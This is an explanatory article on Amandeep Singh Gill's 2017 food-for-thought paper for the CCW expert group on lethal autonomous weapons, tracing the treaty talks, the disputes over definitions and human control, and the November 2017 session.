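# Amandeep Singh Gill's 2017 Food-for-Thought Paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

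## How the paper came to be written, 2013 to 2017

In September 2017 Amandeep Singh Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, circulated a three-page "food-for-thought paper" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Gill was about to chair a new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons. His non-binding paper consisted of questions on technology, military effects, law and ethics for governments to consider before the group first met that November. Its UN symbol is CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.1, in which "CCW" refers to the treaty under which the group worked.

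### The treaty and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans or restricts particular weapons that cause combatants needless suffering or that harm civilians indiscriminately. States adopted it in 1980 and it came into force on 2 December 1983, according to *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The states that have joined the CCW are its "high contracting parties", and UN Geneva's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet* (2017) put their number at 125.

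In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a chapter in the 2018 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Davis and Verbruggen describe the CCW as an umbrella treaty. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. States can add protocols over time, and a party to the convention need not join every one. The original treaty had three, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on landmines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons. States later added one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound by it. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the convention then had 123 parties and the protocol on explosive remnants had 91.

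The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most relevant to this subject. States agreed to it before anyone had acquired or used such a weapon, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017) points out, and in 2016 the parties recorded that there had still been no confirmed use. Campaigners want a sixth protocol that would likewise prohibit autonomous weapons before armies field them.

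The obstacle is that the CCW decides by consensus, unlike the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. A single objecting state can therefore block a mandate or a decision. Angela Kane, a former head of UN disarmament affairs, drew this contrast in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) and thought the consensus rule was clearly one of the convention's attractions for governments. Davis and Verbruggen write that states have exploited the rule and that many discussions within the convention have ended in deadlock as a result.

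### The vocabulary of the talks

Governments had no agreed definition of LAWS in 2017. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered a working one in a collection of essays from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017). He defined an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves but covers some already in service, such as certain missile and rocket defences.

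The United States drew the boundary differently. Its delegate, Meier (2015), said in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that the talks concerned future weapons, and excluded remotely piloted aircraft and other existing systems. The boundary matters because a broad definition could subject equipment that armies already own to new rules.

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets and combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires, among other things, that an attacker call off a strike once it becomes clear that the target is not military. Davison stresses that these duties fall on people, who cannot hand them to a machine.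 His example is a mobile weapon that searches a wide area unsupervised for a long time. The commander who launched it does not know exactly when or where it will strike, so may be unable to make the judgements the law requires.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review the legality of new weapons. At a 2015 meeting, several governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, presented these national reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2015), called reviews and transparency measures "not nearly enough". The ICRC told the meeting that national reviews could not replace international discussion of limits.

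States also debated how much control people must keep over the use of force. In May 2014 Article 36, a British NGO that shares its name with the provision on weapons reviews, asked states to concentrate on "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, according to its *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. Wareham counted eighteen states that took an interest in the phrase during the opening debate in 2015. France called it "too vague". The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording from a 2012 Defense Department directive that neither encourages nor prohibits the development of LAWS.

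The quarrel was also about substance. Wareham wrote that requiring meaningful human control and banning fully autonomous weapons lead to the same result, the first as a positive duty and the second as a negative one. A government that opposed a ban therefore had good reason to be wary of the phrase "meaningful human control".

### Three informal meetings

The subject came to the CCW from human rights diplomacy. In April 2013 the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Christof Heyns, reported on the legal and ethical problems of lethal autonomous robots, and the Human Rights Council discussed them in May. That November the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces the meeting's mandate, which was to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS. Each later mandate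 up to 2016 repeated the words "emerging technologies", and Meier relied on them when he argued that existing weapons were not up for discussion.

France chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014, and 87 countries attended. Kane recalls that few had a national policy on autonomous weapons. The countries acknowledged that existing law applied to any new weapon but could not agree whether autonomous weapons would break it. According to SIPRI, France and the United States both considered it premature to define such weapons.

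Germany's ambassador Michael Biontino, who chaired the second meeting in April 2015, introduced the food-for-thought paper to the LAWS talks. He circulated his a few weeks beforehand with an annotated programme, and both appeared in the official UN languages. Wareham described the paper as detailing the issues for the meeting, and Meier, thanking Biontino for it, said it dealt with the challenges associated with LAWS. The programme, which UNODA lists next to the paper, gives a fair idea of the topics covered. It began with two sessions on technical issues, followed by two on the characteristics of LAWS, one on challenges to IHL, two on "overarching issues" such as ethics, human rights and security, and one on the way ahead. Most of these topics recur in Gill's paper, though the characteristics of LAWS, which had two half-days under Biontino, had no panel of their own under Gill.

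Biontino chaired again in April 2016 and, Kane reports, issued another food-for-thought paper. CCW chairs had used the form since at least July 2005, when a chair-designate presented a four-page paper that the UN's library holds as the United Nations' *Food-for-thought paper* (2005). Others followed in 2010 and 2012, the latter on mines. When Gill circulated his own, he was following what Kane calls "past practice".

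Before the 2016 meeting, the chair had only reported in a personal capacity. This time, according to UNODA, the experts could also agree by consensus on recommendations for the CCW's next five-yearly review conference. Attendance rose to 94 countries, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) considered unusually high for an informal meeting. Fourteen states now wanted a pre-emptive ban, while the United States and Israel spoke of the benefits of greater autonomy. Despite this disagreement, the experts recommended that the review conference set up a formal group.

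### What the 2016 mandate contained

In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference adopted Decision 1, which established an "open-ended" GGE on "emerging technologies" connected with LAWS, within the aims of the CCW. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017, follow the recommendations that the experts had agreed in April, and report to the parties' annual meeting in November. "Open-ended" meant that any interested state could take part, whether or not it had joined the CCW. NGOs could also attend.

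The list of subjects came from the April recommendations, and Davis and Verbruggen set it out in full. First were the characteristics of LAWS and a working definition, together with the application of international law, IHL in particular. After these came:

- human rights law, where applicable
- legal and political responsibility and accountability
- ethical and moral questions
- effects on regional and global security and stability
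- effects on the threshold for armed conflict
- the risk of an arms race
- proliferation, including to and by non-state groups
- risks from cyber operations

Law, ethics and security were on the list of subjects before Gill took the chair, and technology was in the group's title. That left him to decide the order and emphasis.

The decision did not require the group to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners still had some reason to hope that it would lead to one, because earlier GGEs had prepared the way for CCW protocols. Human Rights Watch (2017), a leading member of the campaign, had welcomed the move as a shift to a formal setting from which states could begin negotiations. Kane, too, considered the mandate "rather robust". Governments that opposed new law could read the same text as permission for more discussion, and because the group worked by consensus, they could keep it from going further.

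### How two sessions became one

Delegates at the review conference already knew that money was short. They set two possible dates for the first session, 24 to 28 April or 21 to 25 August 2017, and the April dates would apply only if states had met the financial conditions by 1 March. The second session was to run from 13 to 17 November.

Some states had not paid their assessed share of the convention's costs, and new UN accounting practices required the funds for a meeting to be available 90 days in advance. Arrears that the UN might once have carried now stopped meetings from taking place. Wareham (2018) recounts in *Report on Activities* that the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, who presided over the CCW that year, issued several warnings, moved the April session to August and then cancelled it. Brazil, the largest debtor, had paid nothing since 2010 and owed 70 percent of the total,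 by the campaign's figures. Its payment around September reduced the deficit to $56,000 and allowed the November session to go ahead.

The delay seems to have been caused by a shortage of money. The same shortage stopped the expert meetings on landmines and on explosive remnants of war, and Brazil, far from resisting the talks, called for a ban on LAWS that same November. The campaign wrote that the obstacles were "ostensibly" financial, which hints that it suspected some governments were content with the delay, and perhaps some were.

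The delay left the group five days for a list of topics that its founders had meant to fill ten. On 21 August, the day the cancelled session would have opened, 116 robotics and AI specialists from industry published an open letter urging governments to double their efforts in November. Nine days later, at an informal event that Germany had organised, Human Rights Watch complained that there had been no progress towards a meeting, let alone negotiations. When the group convened, about a year and a half had passed since the last meeting of experts on the subject, in April 2016.

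### The chair and the standing of his paper

The review conference named Gill as chair in Decision 1. Kane attributes the choice of an Indian to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing states, which argued that its turn had come after two Western European chairs.

A GGE chair can influence how a session runs but has almost no control over what it may conclude. Gill was responsible for organising the meeting, with help from the UN disarmament office in Geneva, and he drew up the programme of work and drafted the report. He could also have appointed "friends of the chair", ambassadors who each take charge of a theme, as Biontino did with eight in 2015. He could not widen the mandate, open negotiations or adopt a report over any state's objection. Biontino had more freedom over his report, because his mandate, as UNODA quotes it, let him issue it under his own responsibility.

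The food-for-thought paper was a working paper, a numbered document that records its author's view and commits no one else to it, so it needed nobody's consent. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a disarmament NGO's archive, lists it as "Submitted by the Chairperson". The number put it in the official record. Campaigners could not get their own papers into that record and had to circulate them informally. The paper had no authority over delegations, which could ignore its questions or answer different ones.

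Davis and Verbruggen date the paper to 4 September 2017, two weeks after the cancelled August session was due to begin and ten weeks before the November session opened. This left governments enough time to prepare a written reply. The numbered series for the November session contains nine other papers, all from states or groups of states, including the first papers Russia and the United States had submitted on the subject.

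## What the paper asked, and the dispute over its scope

On the opening day of the November session, EU governments thanked Gill in the European Union's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) for "a broad array of relevant questions and concepts to ponder". Campaigners disliked this breadth more than anything else about the paper.

### The questions and their form

Gill's questions on military effects included whether deploying LAWS could "lower the threshold of use of force" and whether it could "enhance asymmetric deployment of force or covert use of force". Bode and Huelss (2017), two researchers at the University of Kent, quoted both questions and set out to answer them in *The Implications of Emerging Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems for International Peace and Security*.

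The threshold question concerns whether a government uses force at all, rather than how its troops fight. A government that can strike without risking its own people might order attacks that it would otherwise have rejected. Force is asymmetric when the other side cannot reply in kind, and covert when the attacker can hide or deny its part. IHL does not govern the decision to use force, since it binds both sides in a war regardless of who started it or why. An autonomous weapon could therefore meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution in every attack and still make attacks more frequent. The subject was still within the group's remit because the 2016 mandate listed effects on the threshold for armed conflict.

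Both questions favour a yes because they use the word "could", so a government that wanted to answer no would have to rule out the effect altogether. Neither question covers how large the effect might be or which existing weapons to compare LAWS with, and an answer would need both to guide policy.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote, without giving examples, that several of the questions on technology, law and ethics did not directly concern autonomous weapons and could draw the group into wider issues of AI and society. It did not make this complaint about the questions on military effects.

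As chair, Gill needed every delegation's consent, so it suited him to ask questions rather than propose a definition or policy that someone could reject. A state that opposed a ban could discuss the threshold for force without conceding that new law was necessary, and a state that wanted a ban could give the same answer and conclude that new law was needed. The drawback is that delegations' answers to open questions may not converge, whereas they can amend a draft definition until they agree on it or find out exactly where they differ. A chair who chooses the questions also influences what governments prepare for.

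### Gill's reasons for starting with the technology

Gill explained what he wanted from the group's first year, and in what order, in the introduction to *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the essay collection that UNODA (2017) published in the month of the session. He did not go through the paper question by question.

Gill wanted to begin with a thorough review of the technology and of how far armed forces had applied it. He cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to argue that eighteen months is a long time in technology. In his view, the CCW needed to catch up, and states needed facts to build on. CNAS (2017), a Washington defence think tank, gave this view some support a few days before the session. It judged that diplomacy was falling far behind the technology and mentioned newly discovered limits of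 AI as well as new capabilities. A delegate relying on the April 2016 briefings might thus have underestimated some systems and overestimated others.

Gill's plan included civilian technology for two reasons. First, the same advances had peaceful uses, and he pointed to a UN summit in June 2017 that had shown applications of AI in medicine, education, transport and farming. Second, lawmakers had started to regulate civilian autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, and he thought the group could examine these new laws as part of its work on legal and ethical issues.

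Gill did not say what the group might learn from cars. The most likely lesson is about responsibility. Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone, and governments face a similar problem if an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. The comparison is limited because commanders intend some deaths, whereas carmakers try to prevent them all. Traffic law therefore offers no guidance on the law of war's requirements that an attacker choose a lawful target and keep harm to civilians within bounds.

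His other immediate aim was a common understanding of concepts and of what he called "linguistic framing devices". He gave as examples "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement", the rival phrases of the earlier meetings. States would begin to explore policy options only after that, "in the next stage".

This order made good diplomatic sense because supporters and opponents of a ban could both accept a review of the technology. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* reports that in October 2017 Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan repeated their call for a ban at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, while Russia warned there against preventive limits or prohibitions. Gill also expressed no wish to play down the danger, and wrote that the prospect of people losing control over the waging of war to machines might be new this time.

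But the order favoured opponents of a ban, because each year of preparation left less time to prohibit the weapons before armies fielded them. In the foreword to the same collection, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, wrote that no technical barrier to deploying LAWS remained, and that armed forces already used autonomous systems in limited settings such as the open seas. The barriers she saw were "normative", meaning they came from shared ideas of what is acceptable. If she was right, delegates could learn what was coming from a review of the technology, but the review could not settle what they should allow.

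A similar doubt applies to the two phrases about control, which Gill presented as vocabulary on which the group might reach an understanding. Governments had chosen between the phrases with a possible ban in mind, so clearer language would have shown where they disagreed but could not have resolved the disagreement.

### An answer drawn from drones

Bode and Huelss answered yes to Gill's question about the threshold, drawing on the case of armed drones.

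Bode and Huelss start from the UN Charter, which forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. States have not always obeyed, but Bode and Huelss credit the rule with helping to reduce the number of wars between states since 1945. In their account, the rule makes behaviour predictable because governments know what counts as lawful and expect others to know it too.

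Bode and Huelss then argue that the use of drones to kill terrorist suspects has blurred two of the standards on which this predictability depends. One is attribution. On the established view, a state may use force against suspects on another country's territory only if that country clearly sponsors or supports them. But states have attacked members of Al Qaeda and Islamic State in countries with no such link. Some justify this by saying that the host government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat, a test that Bode and Huelss consider speculative and that states apply inconsistently.

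The other standard is imminence. A state may defend itself after an armed attack, and many governments accept that it may also do so when an attack is about to happen. Bode and Huelss write that in drone campaigns, "imminent" has largely lost its connection with time. The reasoning is that terrorist groups are always planning attacks, so any member is always an imminent threat. Nobody then has to show that a particular person was about to do anything, and outsiders could hardly contest the judgement because targeting is secret.

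States have neither written these new readings into a treaty nor followed them uniformly enough to make them customary law. This leaves "grey areas" in which governments can more easily find a justification for using force, which is what Bode and Huelss mean when they say that the threshold has dropped.

Finally they extend the argument to LAWS, for four reasons:

- Autonomous aircraft, among the most advanced LAWS in development, closely resemble drones, so states will probably use them in the same way.
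- Like drones, they put no military personnel at risk. Unlike drones, they do not depend on a communications link that slows their response and that an enemy can jam, which gives states a reason to prefer them.
- Each deployment helps to establish what other states regard as normal. Such de facto norms can form outside any negotiation, and once they exist a comprehensive ban becomes less likely.
- Algorithms already sift the data from which drone operators choose targets, and the people who approve a strike find the results hard to question. Delegating more of the selection would make these decisions more opaque still.

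It is unclear how much of this depends on drones. Bode and Huelss themselves trace the strain on the law to the rise of threats from non-state groups, and a government could make the same claims about attribution and imminence to defend a raid by special forces or piloted aircraft. Showing that drones lowered the threshold would require evidence that governments ordered strikes they would not have ordered by other means. The brief has no figures on strikes and does not compare drones with other means. Its mechanism is plausible, because a long campaign of strikes is easier to sustain when no pilot can be shot down or captured, but the legal history alone does not establish it.

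A larger difficulty is that a person still selects a drone's target and fires. Wareham made this point in *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems* on the day the session opened, although she also saw armed drones as part of a trend towards autonomy. Drones and LAWS both avoid risk to a crew, and drones have already brought whatever temptation comes with that. Any further effect of autonomy must come from features that drones lack, such as the ability to operate without a communications link, and drone practice provides little evidence about those features.

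Even the lack of a link to an operator could make a government either more or less willing to use such a weapon. Bode and Huelss treat it as an attraction, but Wareham considered it a danger because a weapon out of contact might make poor choices about the use of force. A government planning a covert strike would presumably want to be able to call it off, and so might prefer a drone, though a reckless government might not care. Wareham also feared that fully autonomous weapons, acting faster than people can, would cause conflicts to "spiral rapidly out of control", which would increase violence without anyone deciding to lower the threshold for using force.

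The analogy is also limited to autonomous aircraft that hunt suspects in a country with which the attacker is not at war. It has little bearing on a system that shoots down incoming rockets, or on an autonomous vessel in a war between two navies, where the argument about attribution would hardly arise. Bode and Huelss quote Gill's second question but never return to asymmetric or covert force by name. Their remarks on risk-free strikes and secret targeting are relevant to the question but do not answer it.

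The comparison with remotely piloted aircraft concerns how states behave when they acquire a weapon they can use without losing their own people. The United States did not count these aircraft as LAWS and could have dismissed the comparison as out of scope, but that would not have refuted the argument. It also maintained that LAWS did not yet exist. If so, nobody could observe their effect on the threshold for using force, and experience with similar weapons was the best evidence available.

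The worry was common. Nakamitsu wrote that LAWS might lower barriers to force, and Pakistan had told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that they lower the threshold of war. Acheson reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) that Finland, Zambia and China also raised it in Geneva. Bode and Huelss added a mechanism that others could examine. Their case is good for autonomous aircraft in counter-terrorism but mostly conjecture beyond that.

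### The campaign's objections

Just before the session, the campaign criticised the agenda as "too narrow in some respects and too broad in others". The two complaints were consistent because the group had only five days, and discussing AI in general left less time for weapons. The campaign directed some of its criticism at the questions in the food-for-thought paper and some at the programme of work, both of which Gill had drawn up.

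The charge that the paper was too broad rested on the group's mandate. The campaign described this mandate as covering questions related to the emerging technologies "of" lethal autonomous weapons systems. The wording that states had adopted, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) repeats, was "emerging technologies in the area of" these systems. This looser wording favours Gill. A review of machine learning or sensors fits easily within it, since the same components go into weapons. The law on self-driving cars fits less well, though it might help with accountability, and a general discussion of AI and society would not fit.

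Gill's reasons therefore answer the claim that a technology review lay outside the mandate. They do less to answer the complaint about time, because a topic within the mandate could still be a poor use of one of the five days. Wareham wanted delegates to concentrate on the weapons themselves, and the campaign thought the programme left too little room for proliferation, security and the human control that future weapons would need.

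The campaign also thought the CCW still relied too heavily on outside experts. It argued that after four years of listening to them, officials should state where they would draw the line on autonomy. By its count, 25 invited speakers were due to address the panels, compared with 34 in 2016 and 30 in 2015, so the reliance had at least decreased. Gill defended the practice on the grounds that private companies were driving the technology and that diplomats, soldiers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists learned from one another. That is a good reason to invite engineers to explain what a system can do, but it has no bearing on where the line should be, which only governments could decide.

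Gill and Human Rights Watch held similar views on involving industry. Speaking on the third day of the session, Human Rights Watch (2017) noted that Gill had been promoting action at international, national and industry levels, and said the campaign had followed the same model since 2013. But Human Rights Watch wanted this action to produce a pre-emptive ban, while Gill had left its purpose open.

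His reasons do not hold at all for human rights. The campaign complained that the subject was "missing completely from the agenda", and that for the first time the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions would not address a CCW meeting on these weapons. The omission mattered because police and border guards might use autonomous weapons outside war, where human rights law, not IHL, is the main constraint. In February 2016 the rapporteur and a colleague responsible for freedom of assembly had recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

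Gill gave no reason for leaving human rights off the agenda, and he mentioned them only when listing the fields of the collection's contributors. He might have argued that the CCW is a treaty about warfare and that the Human Rights Council could deal with policing, and his introduction stressed the convention's roots in humanitarian law. But the mandate included human rights law where applicable. The EU, which was not asking for a ban, also named human rights law among the rules the group should ensure were applied.

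The campaign wrote that many had hoped the group would at least begin to form an idea of what a working definition might contain, but Gill had postponed the discussion until 2018. Ireland had asked for a working definition in October. The EU thanked Gill for his paper but placed the characteristics of LAWS and a working definition first among the issues on which the group should focus. The 2016 mandate had also listed them first.

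Gill would answer that states should understand the technology before they try to define it. This has some merit, because a definition based on outdated briefings might miss the systems that matter. But delegates also need some idea of what counts as an autonomous weapon before they can decide which technology to review. A provisional definition would have met both concerns, and the campaign was asking for little more than that. Gill's wish for a common understanding of concepts was similar. In their reply from Kent, Bode and Huelss added to the case for haste by warning that the developments they described would go unchallenged until states agreed on a definition of LAWS, on autonomy, or on how much human supervision was acceptable.

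Gill postponed the discussion, but delegations started it anyway. Belgium had submitted a paper called "Towards a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the United States had submitted one on the systems' characteristics. Reaching Critical Will lists both in the same numbered series as Gill's paper. According to UNODA, delegates discussed characterisation, the group's term for describing the systems without legally defining them, in April 2018, with a compilation of the views from November to refer to. The five-month postponement took up a substantial part of the time left for a campaign that wanted states to adopt a negotiating mandate by the end of 2018.

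## How the paper was used at the November 2017 session

Gill arranged the expert panels under his paper's headings when the group met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017. He also gave delegations Wednesday afternoon to discuss the paper itself.

Eighty-six countries took part, eight fewer than in April 2016. In *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, Teicher (2025) considered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the most visible and outspoken group there, at least in public. By Wareham's count, 49 countries and the Non-Aligned Movement made general statements, which filled Monday and Wednesday mornings.

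### The expert panels

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists panels on technology, military effects, legal and ethical matters, and "crosscutting" issues. The first three correspond to the headings of Gill's paper. This is weak evidence of the paper's influence, because Gill also drew up the programme, and Biontino's 2015 programme covered most of the same subjects.

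The technology panel on Monday afternoon had six speakers from universities and industry. According to Acheson's *Confronting reality* (2017), most agreed that armed forces could already deploy crude autonomous weapons, such as one set to attack a single category of people. Engineers could not yet build a weapon that made the judgements IHL requires. Gary Marcus of New York University said this was partly because AI systems of the time could tell objects apart if they had plenty of data, but coped badly with unusual situations and lacked common sense.

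Russia objected that LAWS were still far off, and the panellists replied that this was true only of lawful ones. Two days later, Russia again told the group that nobody would deploy such weapons "any time soon". This was a small but discouraging sign for Gill's hope that a review of the technology would give states facts to build on.

Gill tried to keep Monday's discussion on AI and autonomy in general. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services used self-driving cars to explain why a system that learns is harder to debug than ordinary software, and Harmony Mothibe of the South African firm BotsZA talked about AI in farming. But panellists and delegates kept returning to weapons. Sweden asked whether anyone could verify a ban, and Cuba asked whether a ban would interfere with peaceful uses. Marcus and Stuart Russell of Berkeley thought that verification could work as it does for chemical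 weapons, with industry's cooperation, and the panel seemed to agree that civilian AI would not suffer. The campaign had feared that Gill's questions would draw the group into general talk about AI and society, but the delegates prevented that, at least on Monday.

Gill seems to have wanted a calmer debate as well as a broader one. The Guardian's *'Robots are not taking over,' says head of UN body* (2017), a news agency story from the last day of the session, quotes him warning against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue".

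Acheson reported in *Losing control* (2017) that the speakers on military effects, who met on Tuesday morning, were more enthusiastic about autonomous weapons than those on technology or law. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US military academy at West Point argued that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, because better information and faster decisions would allow troops to attack a single combatant in a city. Egypt asked whether biased programming might increase casualties instead. Sierra Leone asked who would be responsible if a system malfunctioned, but Korpela's reply did not cover malfunctions. Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the British defence ministry said that soldiers never want unpredictable equipment, for tactical as well as moral reasons. This assumes that soldiers can tell which equipment is unpredictable, and David Shim of KAIST, a South Korean research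 institute, said that complex systems would need a new kind of testing.

The panel mostly discussed how troops would fight and hardly touched Gill's questions about the threshold for force and about asymmetric or covert force. Egypt came closest when it asked how LAWS would affect parity among states. Lydia Kostopoulos of the US National Defense University said it was too early to tell, and Gill left the question for later discussions, although he had asked something similar in writing. National statements were more direct. On Monday Pakistan had effectively answered yes to the questions about the threshold and covert force, repeating its October warning about the threshold and predicting more targeted killings and clandestine operations.

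On Tuesday afternoon the legal and ethical panel considered whether existing law and national weapons reviews were enough. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC called the reviews crucial but thought that when states applied old rules to such new technology, one government might accept a weapon that another would restrict. She also said that IHL requires a direct link between what a human operator intends and what the attack does. France asked why anyone needed ethical rules beyond the law. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur answered that the rule of proportionality plainly applies to autonomous weapons, but someone has to interpret it in each case, and this involves values as well as procedure.

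China and the United States asked what the group could learn from self-driving cars, a comparison Gill had favoured. Lucas Bento, a lawyer, saw useful lessons but noted that autonomous weapons, unlike cars, have violence as their purpose.

The cross-cutting panel on Friday morning went beyond the paper's three headings. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) draws on the UN's summary of the panel. Speakers discussed how the owner of an autonomous weapon might deal with a newly discovered security flaw, by repairing the software remotely, recalling the weapon, or relying on a fail-safe. They also discussed ethical design standards from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

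The panel's advice on concepts was more relevant to the diplomacy. The panel thought it was a mistake to consider only full autonomy, or to treat autonomy as a property of a whole weapon, since a weapon may navigate by itself and still need a person to choose its target. This advice would have been useful to delegates arguing about definitions, but Gill had circulated his draft report the day before.

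### The discussion of 15 November

Gill had invited comments on his questions. Sixteen delegations, fewer than a fifth of the countries present, spoke in Wednesday's discussion of the paper. They included China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, but not Britain or Israel. According to Acheson, delegations began to focus on what the group should do next.

Algeria, Argentina, Chile, Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan repeated their support for a ban. Egypt answered the objection that states must first define the weapons by saying that states had begun work on the ban on blinding lasers without a definition. France and Germany considered a ban premature and promoted their proposal for a political declaration that would not be legally binding, possibly followed by a code of conduct. They also proposed a committee of technical experts to advise the CCW. Switzerland thought a declaration could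 describe the characteristics of the weapons and commit governments to some level of human control. Cuba had concerns about both the declaration and an expert committee with limited membership. Brazil wanted a treaty but could accept a declaration if it helped states agree on a definition and on the application of IHL.

Several governments preferred to improve national weapons reviews, and the Netherlands suggested a guide to best practice. Switzerland pointed out that an autonomous weapon may exchange data with older systems that nobody reviewed because they were not weapons. Connecting them could change whether they are legally suitable, and a review of the weapon by itself could miss this.

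The most precise exchange of the afternoon was about human control. The Netherlands argued that a ban was unnecessary as long as people kept meaningful control in the "wider loop" of decisions behind an attack, because no additional ethical issues would then arise. The wider loop includes planning the mission, choosing the weapon and deciding to launch it, while the inner loop is the selection and attack of a particular target. For example, if a commander sent a weapon to destroy tanks in a certain valley for one hour, on the Dutch view the commander could exercise control by fixing the type of target, the place and the time, even if nobody approved each shot.

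Brazil replied that the wider loop helps decide who is responsible but not which weapons can comply with IHL, because compliance requires human control in the inner loop. If a bus full of civilians drove into the valley after the launch, the commander would still be answerable, but perhaps nobody could stop the attack. The Dutch position is strongest when the weapon operates in a small area for a short time, because little is likely to change. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time, the case that had worried the ICRC. Brazil was still interested in the Dutch definition of meaningful human control and wanted more work on it in 2018.

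The United States argued for "human judgment", saying that the phrase directs attention to people, to whom international law applies. It also said that no fixed or minimum level of control suits every weapon. This second point has some merit, because a ship's crew defending itself against incoming missiles has no time for the deliberation that an attack in a town demands. But without a minimum, a government can call almost any level of judgement appropriate, and other governments have no agreed standard for objecting.

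Some speakers did address Gill's subjects. China gave the fullest reply to his question about the threshold for using force. It predicted that wars would break out more often if robots did the fighting, because fewer casualties and lower economic costs would weaken opposition to war at home. Panama asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the user would be responsible for unlawful harm, and the Netherlands thought holding commanders responsible was enough. Evans, too, sorts the afternoon's remarks under technology, military effects, and law and ethics.

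Acheson and Wareham both supported a ban and may have given the policy debate more prominence than a neutral observer would have. But much of what Acheson reports opponents of a ban saying that afternoon is also about policy. Delegations were free to answer questions other than the chair's, and most did.

### The governments' working papers

The nine working papers from governments contain few obvious replies to Gill. None of the titles that Reaching Critical Will lists mentions his paper. The Netherlands (WP.2) and Russia (WP.8) both began their titles with "Examination of various dimensions of emerging technologies". That wording comes from the group's agenda item under which states submitted their papers, though it resembles Gill's scheme.

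Two papers addressed what LAWS are, a question Gill had postponed discussing. Belgium's paper (WP.3) examined autonomy, unpredictability and intentionality as elements of a definition. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (WP.7, 2017) recommended that the group identify characteristics and not negotiate a definition. A second American paper (WP.6) dealt with autonomy in weapon systems.

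The papers on law fit Gill's headings best. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on weapons reviews (WP.5), and Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach (WP.9), which starts from how states can apply and obey existing law. When the Swiss delegation presented its own paper on Tuesday, it separated the legal question of how much control is necessary to prevent unlawful results from the moral question of whether to delegate decisions about life and death at all.

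The remaining papers were mainly about policy. France and Germany set out their declaration in WP.4. The Non-Aligned Movement submitted general principles in WP.10 and called for a legally binding instrument during the session.

No title refers to the threshold for using force or to asymmetric or covert force, though the Dutch and Russian titles are broad enough that those papers could cover both subjects. The brief by Bode and Huelss, which was outside the official series, remained the most explicit reply to these questions.

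### What the group agreed

Gill presented a first draft of the group's report on Thursday. On Friday afternoon he released a revised version and his own summary of the discussions, and the group adopted the report by consensus at about seven that evening.

Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists the main conclusions, the first of which is that states must obey the whole of IHL whatever weapon is involved, and that this covers the "potential development and use" of LAWS. This falls under the paper's legal heading, but governments had accepted it since 2014. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) recounts that the wording caused more trouble than the principle. China wanted to delete the paragraph because IHL might rule the weapons out altogether. Switzerland answered that the text did not legitimise any weapon,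 and eight other states also wanted to keep it. Brazil and Egypt disliked the word "potential", since the group might need to consider some existing systems. The word stayed in the text after Gill replied that removing it would imply that states had already deployed LAWS, a question he was trying to avoid.

The group also agreed that states remain responsible for any new weapon they deploy in armed conflict. This too matches the paper's legal heading, but the 2016 mandate had already listed responsibility and accountability. The agreement leaves open Panama's question about responsibility among the programmer, the manufacturer and the user.

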